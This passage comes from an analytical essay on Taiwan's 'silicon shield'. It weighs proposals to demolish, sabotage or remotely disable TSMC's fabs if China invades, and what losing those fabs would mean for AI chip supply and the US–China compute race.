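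The National Interest's critique adds that Taiwan would need advanced chips to build missiles. This objection is weaker, since Taiwan would fight a short war mostly with missiles it already had, and a long war would probably shut down the fabs anyway. The critique also cites the strategist Dieter Lutz's point that deterrence normally threatens the enemy's assets, not one's own. McKinney and Harris's plan does threaten something China values, its chip supply, but Taiwan would lose more than China if it carried out the threat.

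McKinney and Harris argued that even the full set of punishments would be "far less devastating to the people of Taiwan" than a war between the great powers fought in and around the island. That is very likely true, but Taiwan could suffer both. Demolition would add to the damage of an invasion, and nothing in the plan prevents the United States from joining the war. The argument holds only if the threat makes war less likely, or if Taiwan would otherwise rely on an American intervention that made the war much worse.

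McKinney's better answer to Flournoy's $2 trillion figure was that an invasion would do enormous economic damage anyway, and that her objection implied the United States would go on buying chips from an occupied Taiwan.

### Stopping the fabs without blowing them up

Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, told legislators on 12 October 2022 that nobody needed to destroy the plants. He said TSMC depends on suppliers around the world, above all on the Dutch company ASML for the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. If they stopped supplying TSMC, he said, production would end no matter who owned the plants.

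Yadav and Reason compared four ways for Taiwan to respond and gave a verdict on each, but didn't rank them. The last column of this table is an assessment added to theirs.

| Option | Yadav and Reason's verdict | Does it deter, or only deny China working fabs? |
|---|---|---|
| Demolish the fabs | Limited credibility; little or no effect on an invasion | Deters only if announced and believed; denies the fabs if carried out in time |
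| Sabotage key equipment | A last resort, but more credible than demolition | Mostly denies; deters if Beijing expects it |
| Evacuate key staff | Unlikely, because of the logistics | Mostly denies, and only if the right people leave |
| Rely on sanctions and international law | Sanctions probable but hard to sustain; law unlikely to stop China | Sanctions can deter; neither disables a fab |

The distinction in the last column matters because a secret plan can deny China the fabs but cannot deter an invasion. Chen's argument can do both if Beijing accepts it. If China's leaders already think the captured plants would be useless, q is high even without explosives, and the fabs are not a reason to invade. McKinney doubts that they do. He wrote that such statements work "almost as invitations to take TSMC", because Chinese engineers would probably find a good enough solution in time, as they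 had with an older generation of lithography.

**Withholding tools, parts and service.** The Council on Foreign Relations article recommends this, noting that three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, make machinery that chipmakers cannot replace. Taiwan would not have to act during an invasion, and existing export controls show that governments are willing to bear the cost. Yadav and Reason doubt that broad sanctions would last, and point out that Turkey, Saudi Arabia and Thailand didn't join those on Russia. An embargo on chipmaking tools is easier to maintain because so few countries make them. But it also has a commitment problem, because after a conquest, countries short of chips would be tempted to let the suppliers return in exchange for a share of the output.

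The National Interest's critique preferred a chip embargo to demolition. In the Global Taiwan Institute's *TSMC*, Eric Chan proposed using chips against grey-zone pressure, meaning coercion short of war, such as the swarms of Chinese fishing boats and dredgers around Taiwan's outlying islands. He suggested that Taiwan quietly delay TSMC's $2.8 billion expansion in Nanjing or hold back exports whenever the pressure rose. Taiwan could impose such a penalty gradually and lift it later, so the threat is more credible than demolition. But Taiwan can withhold only what China still buys, and it loses control of the exports once China holds the fabs.

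**Evacuating engineers.** TSMC had about 73,000 staff when Yadav and Reason wrote, so they considered moving only the engineers whose knowledge Chinese chipmakers could not replace. Someone would have to identify these people in advance, and Taiwan would have to hold out long enough to get them to Japan or South Korea. Their departure would slow production at the fabs when Taiwan needed money for the war, and some might never come back. Chiu said in October 2022 that none of the military's war games included such an evacuation.

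In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, in a story carried by the Taipei Times (2024), that ASML could remotely shut down its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the smallest features on advanced chips. The story's anonymous sources said ASML had reassured Dutch officials that it could do this, and that the Netherlands had run simulations of an invasion. They also said the machines soon stop working without ASML's spare parts. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch foreign trade ministry declined to comment. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had told CNN in 2022, "If there is a military invasion you will render TSMC factory non-operable".

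McKinney welcomed the report as a modified version of his own idea. He now saw advantages in a "soft kill", which avoids accidental triggering and is more credible because it involves a company and a government outside Taiwan. The Dutch would not be destroying their own main industry, and would not have to decide under bombardment. If ASML could restart the machines after a Chinese defeat, Taiwan would also have less reason to object. But the easier the machines are to restart, the more Beijing can hope to get them running, either with its own engineers or by bargaining with the Netherlands. McKinney also warned that China might cut Taiwan's communications before a shutdown order got through. The reported shut-off covers only the EUV machines, so it would not by itself stop the older production lines that make chips for cars and many weapons.

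## What would losing the fabs do to AI and the US–China competition?

AI companies would lose most of their supply of new chips if TSMC's fabs stopped, whether because of explosives, missiles or a remote shutdown. A finished AI chip combines a processor, made in a fab, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feed it data and come mainly from South Korean companies. A packaging plant joins the two. TSMC calls its packaging process CoWoS, for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate.

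### How much of the supply is in Taiwan?

Taiwan makes virtually all of the chips that train and run the leading AI models, according to *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, a Lawfare article by two Washington analysts (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025). That was still roughly true in late 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, reports that TSMC has the vast majority of the world's capacity at 3 and 5 nanometres, the manufacturing generations that current AI chips use. Nearly all of TSMC's working capacity at those generations is in Taiwan.

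TSMC also does 90 percent of the industry's advanced packaging, and in June 2026 its CoWoS capacity fell about 20 percent short of demand, according to the news site Domino Theory. The 90 percent figure depends on what counts as advanced packaging. The research firm DIGITIMES forecast in 2025 that 28 percent of the world's CoWoS-type capacity in 2026 would use similar processes instead of CoWoS itself. But some of the companies offering them, such as ASE, are also Taiwanese.

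Packaging would be harder to replace than processors. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor production. So if a small part of the world's advanced fabs survived, governments could make up much of the loss by switching their output from phones to AI, but there would be almost nowhere to package the processors. AI's share of processor production has probably grown since. In January 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said customers had told him its silicon was now the bottleneck, as quoted in *TSMC Risk*, an article in Ben Thompson's newsletter Stratechery.

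### What could replace it, and when?

TSMC's one working fab in Arizona opened in late 2024 and makes 4-nanometre chips, including some for Nvidia. Apple's executive chair, Tim Cook, said the fab would pass 100 million Apple chips by the end of 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*). But as Thompson pointed out in January 2026, chips from Arizona still had to go back to Taiwan for packaging and testing. Without Taiwan's plants, the Arizona fab could keep making processors, but someone else would have to package them.

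The rest of the site is still being planned or built. TSMC aims to start volume production of 3-nanometre chips at its second Arizona fab in the second half of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). It plans to complete two packaging plants there by 2028, TVBS News reported. TSMC lists six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre as its current plans. It announced four more plants in July 2026, which would bring the total to 12, but describes them only as an "intent" and has given no construction or production dates for them, according to BTW Media.

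On 4 December 2026 TSMC broke ground on the fifth fab, which has no public production date either. At the ceremony Wei announced another $100 billion of investment, and President Trump said this brought the total to $365 billion. TSMC then told Reuters that this was the same $100 billion it had announced in July and that the total was still $265 billion, according to the Chinese news report *台积电否认对美追加1000亿美元投资* (凤凰网, 2026). A White House official still repeated the higher figure. So the December announcement added no money to the July plan, and it will add no chips for years, since Wei says a new fab takes two to three years to build. Finding people to run it is also difficult, because the United States is short of engineers who can maintain such complex machinery, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

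Samsung and Intel could replace some of the processors. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the market researcher IDC, wrote that Samsung was gradually getting more working chips from its 2-nanometre process, and that it had a $16.5 billion contract with Tesla and orders for one of Nvidia's AI chips. Thompson thought that Intel had not fully caught up with TSMC but was "at least in the ballpark". Neither company could quickly take over TSMC's orders, because their processes differ from TSMC's and a customer needs years to get a chip working on a new one. The industry site t.media expected neither to erode TSMC's dominance in 2026. Both might provide some relief within two or three years of a disaster, but a full replacement would probably take until the 2030s.

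### The installed chips would keep running

Destroying TSMC's fabs would not affect the chips they have already made. In January 2026 the world's data centres had AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, a common yardstick, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). But this stock is growing very fast, and that growth would stop. Broadcom, which helps Google design its AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

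Suppose installed compute is 100 when the fabs stop. If it would otherwise have doubled every year, it would have reached 400 after two years, an addition of 300. If only a tenth of that addition still gets built, the total is 130. But compute has been growing faster than this. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months. When additions grow steadily for several years, the total ends up growing at about the same rate, so the table's second row assumes that the total doubles every nine months. The third row assumes that it triples every year, as it did in 2025 according to another Epoch AI estimate.

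| Growth without the loss | Compute after two years, fabs working | Compute after two years, a tenth of additions |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 400 | 130 |
| Doubles every nine months | 635 | 154 |
| Triples every year | 900 | 180 |

At the nine-month rate, the world would have about a quarter of the compute it expected. It would take two years to reach the level it would otherwise have reached in under six months. AI companies would have to divide a nearly fixed stock of chips between training new models and serving existing users.

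The surviving tenth is a guess based on TSMC's share of packaging, and it should rise as plants open elsewhere. The calculation omits chip failures from wear, stockpiles of finished chips, and software improvements that get more work from the same hardware. It also excludes the effects of a war on South Korean memory, shipping and electricity supplies. It doesn't account for who owns the compute either. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

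### Does China still depend on TSMC?

McKinney and Harris assumed in 2021 that China could not do without TSMC. American export controls have since forced China to get by with far fewer AI chips from TSMC.

China's leading AI chips are Huawei's Ascend series, made by Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC). Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Multiplying these figures suggests that Huawei's chips for the year have about 0.5 percent of the total computing power of Nvidia's. By 2028 Epoch expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 times but the gap in computing power per gigabyte to grow to nine times, which would put Huawei at about 1 percent. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis concludes that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many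 AI chips by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's output. Other Chinese companies also design AI chips, but Huawei is the largest. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

China can still get some Taiwan-made chips. In January 2026 the United States was moving to let Nvidia sell it the H200, which is older than Nvidia's best chip. The Council on Foreign Relations analysis warned that if China got three million H200s in 2026, they would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Smugglers bring in more chips, though Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubted that smuggling could make up for what the export controls block. Nobody outside China has a firm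 total for the country's computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* offered an estimate and expressed hope that the US government secretly had a credible one of its own.

In 2024 the head of Huawei's cloud business said nobody would deny that China faced limited computing power, and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek later delayed a model because it lacked computing power, according to Powers-Riggs and Bresnick. Epoch AI found that Chinese developers still prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is full of bugs and badly documented.

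So China's loss if the fabs are destroyed (D in the earlier decision model) has probably fallen. If D falls from 30 to 10 and the other numbers stay the same, invading is worth 80 − 60 − 9.5 = 10.5 to Beijing even when the chance of destruction is 0.95. Waiting is worth −5, so Beijing invades. The threat now lowers the value of invading by only 2.5, and it would deter Beijing only if D were above about 26.

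The figure of 10 is illustrative and may be too low. Chinese factories still assemble phones and computers that use TSMC's chips, and export controls don't restrict most of that trade. McKinney and Harris exaggerated when they wrote in 2024 that soon nothing would be left to take away. But most of what remains is ordinary commerce, which a war would wreck anyway.

### Could China want the fabs gone?

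Besides reducing China's loss, the controls may have given it a reason to attack sooner. Thompson argued in *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (Stratechery, February 2025) that they had made China less dependent on TSMC while America's whole AI industry came to rely on it. He thought China had held off from attacking partly because its position improved every year. But if the United States was about to build AI that mattered militarily and China could not, he argued, waiting would become riskier than attacking.

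In January 2026 he went further, arguing that Chinese missiles could destroy the fabs without an invasion, and that if only the United States had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be "taking TSMC off of the board". Powers-Riggs and Bresnick had made a similar argument in 2025, adding that the opportunity was shrinking because the United States would probably depend less on Taiwan after about 2030.

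If they are right, the demolition threat could backfire. Suppose Beijing values slowing American AI at 20 and expects to lose only 10 from the fabs' destruction. Destroying them is then a net gain of 10, so a threat that raises the chance of destruction from 0.7 to 0.95 adds 2.5 to the value of invading, raising it from 27 to 29.5. Holding back would also become worse for China, because it would be falling behind while it waited. And the threat could not deter a missile strike meant to destroy the fabs, since it only promises the result China wants.

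There are reasons to doubt that Beijing would act on this. China's economy, which already has high youth unemployment and a property slump, would suffer too. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick themselves expect politics to matter more than AI in any decision about Taiwan, and they think Beijing may regard talk of human-level AI as hype. China seems more interested in using AI in areas such as robotics.

China's own chip production is also vulnerable. Thompson noted that SMIC's 7-nanometre process, which makes Huawei's AI chips, depends almost completely on Western equipment. Loopholes in the export controls have let China keep buying this equipment, and an attack on Taiwan would give the United States and its allies a strong reason to close them. If they did, China would struggle to expand production just when it hoped to catch up.

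Even if it managed to, the United States would start far ahead. The five American companies had more than 10 million H100-equivalents of installed compute at the end of 2025, about 75 times what Epoch projects for Horinger in early 2028. Destroying the fabs would stop that lead from growing but wouldn't give China a lead. A government that feared an American breakthrough might settle for that, but it would have to strike before the breakthrough, because the United States could keep running a decisive system on the chips it already had. Beijing would therefore have to start a war over an advantage that might never appear. The motive Thompson describes is a weak reason to attack by itself, though it could persuade a leader who was already close to invading for other reasons.

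Thompson wanted to make China need TSMC again. He proposed letting China buy Nvidia's best chips and letting Huawei order from TSMC, while banning sales of chipmaking tools to China. This would raise D, though he admitted that some of his proposals might be dangerous. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compared selling China such chips to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". According to the Council on Foreign Relations analysis, H200 sales would help Chinese labs close the gap with American ones. Both objections are about losing the AI competition, but Thompson was trying to prevent a war, and selling the chips could reduce that risk even as it made losing the competition more likely.

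### Would captured fabs help China?

Other analysts fear that China would capture the fabs in working order and escape its shortage of compute. But Defense Priorities' *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024) calls the fabs a "hollow prize" because they depend on foreign suppliers.

China probably couldn't run the fabs at full capacity, but it makes so little computing power now that even a small fraction of TSMC's output could matter. If captured plants supplied just 2 percent of the computing power Nvidia ships in 2026, they would make about four times as much as Huawei. The obstacle would be high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is Huawei's main constraint in 2026. TSMC doesn't make it, and South Korean and American suppliers would be very unlikely to sell it to an occupier. Epoch expects China to produce more HBM by 2028, and Huawei's weak processors to become a larger part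 of its problem. TSMC's fabs could help China make better processors, so they may become more worth capturing over time, provided China could keep the machines running without the companies that built them.

### What moving production to Arizona changes

Every fab that opens in Arizona reduces what the United States would lose if Taiwan's fabs were destroyed. This makes American support for the demolition threat more credible and gives China less to gain by cutting off America's chips. China would still lose about as much, since Washington could stop Arizona's chips from reaching it. But a Chinese leader who wanted to hurt American AI would have a reason to act before the new plants were ready.

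Moving chipmaking to the United States could weaken Taiwan's silicon shield. In September 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that Taiwan should move half of its chipmaking capacity there. Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, replied that Taipei would not agree to such a split. Asia Times linked her refusal to a belief among Taiwan's people that the shield helps protect them.

The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, thinks Taiwan has little to fear from new chip plants in the United States. It expects that demand will grow faster than American production and that the United States would probably need decades to match Taiwan's cluster of suppliers and skilled workers. Most advanced chips would therefore still come from Taiwan, and the silicon shield would lose little of its strength. The center worries more about American politicians who talk as if the island won't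 matter once enough production has moved, because such talk unsettles Taiwan's public and helps those who say the United States can't be trusted.

Lyle Goldstein, a specialist on China's military, accepts that fabs in the United States should in principle make the country less dependent on foreign supplies in a crisis. But in *Don’t let Taiwan’s silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, Goldstein (2026) argued that TSMC's investment in them may come to look like a large bribe that would give the United States a bigger economic interest in protecting Taiwan and could help drag it into a war. He said that protecting TSMC's plants in Taiwan could not justify American military intervention.

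The two views disagree more about whether the shield is good than about whether it will last. Goldstein's worry best fits the next few years, when Arizona will still rely on Taiwan for packaging and research and Washington will have a growing stake in a company it can't yet do without. If the American plants ever become self-sufficient, the economic case for defending Taiwan should weaken. The Stimson Center's forecast that this is decades away looks sound for replacing Taiwan altogether, but securing the supply of AI chips would take much less. Those chips, America's most important supply, accounted for only about an eighth of advanced processor production in 2025, so a few Arizona fabs and enough packaging plants might meet that need long before the rest of the industry could manage without Taiwan.
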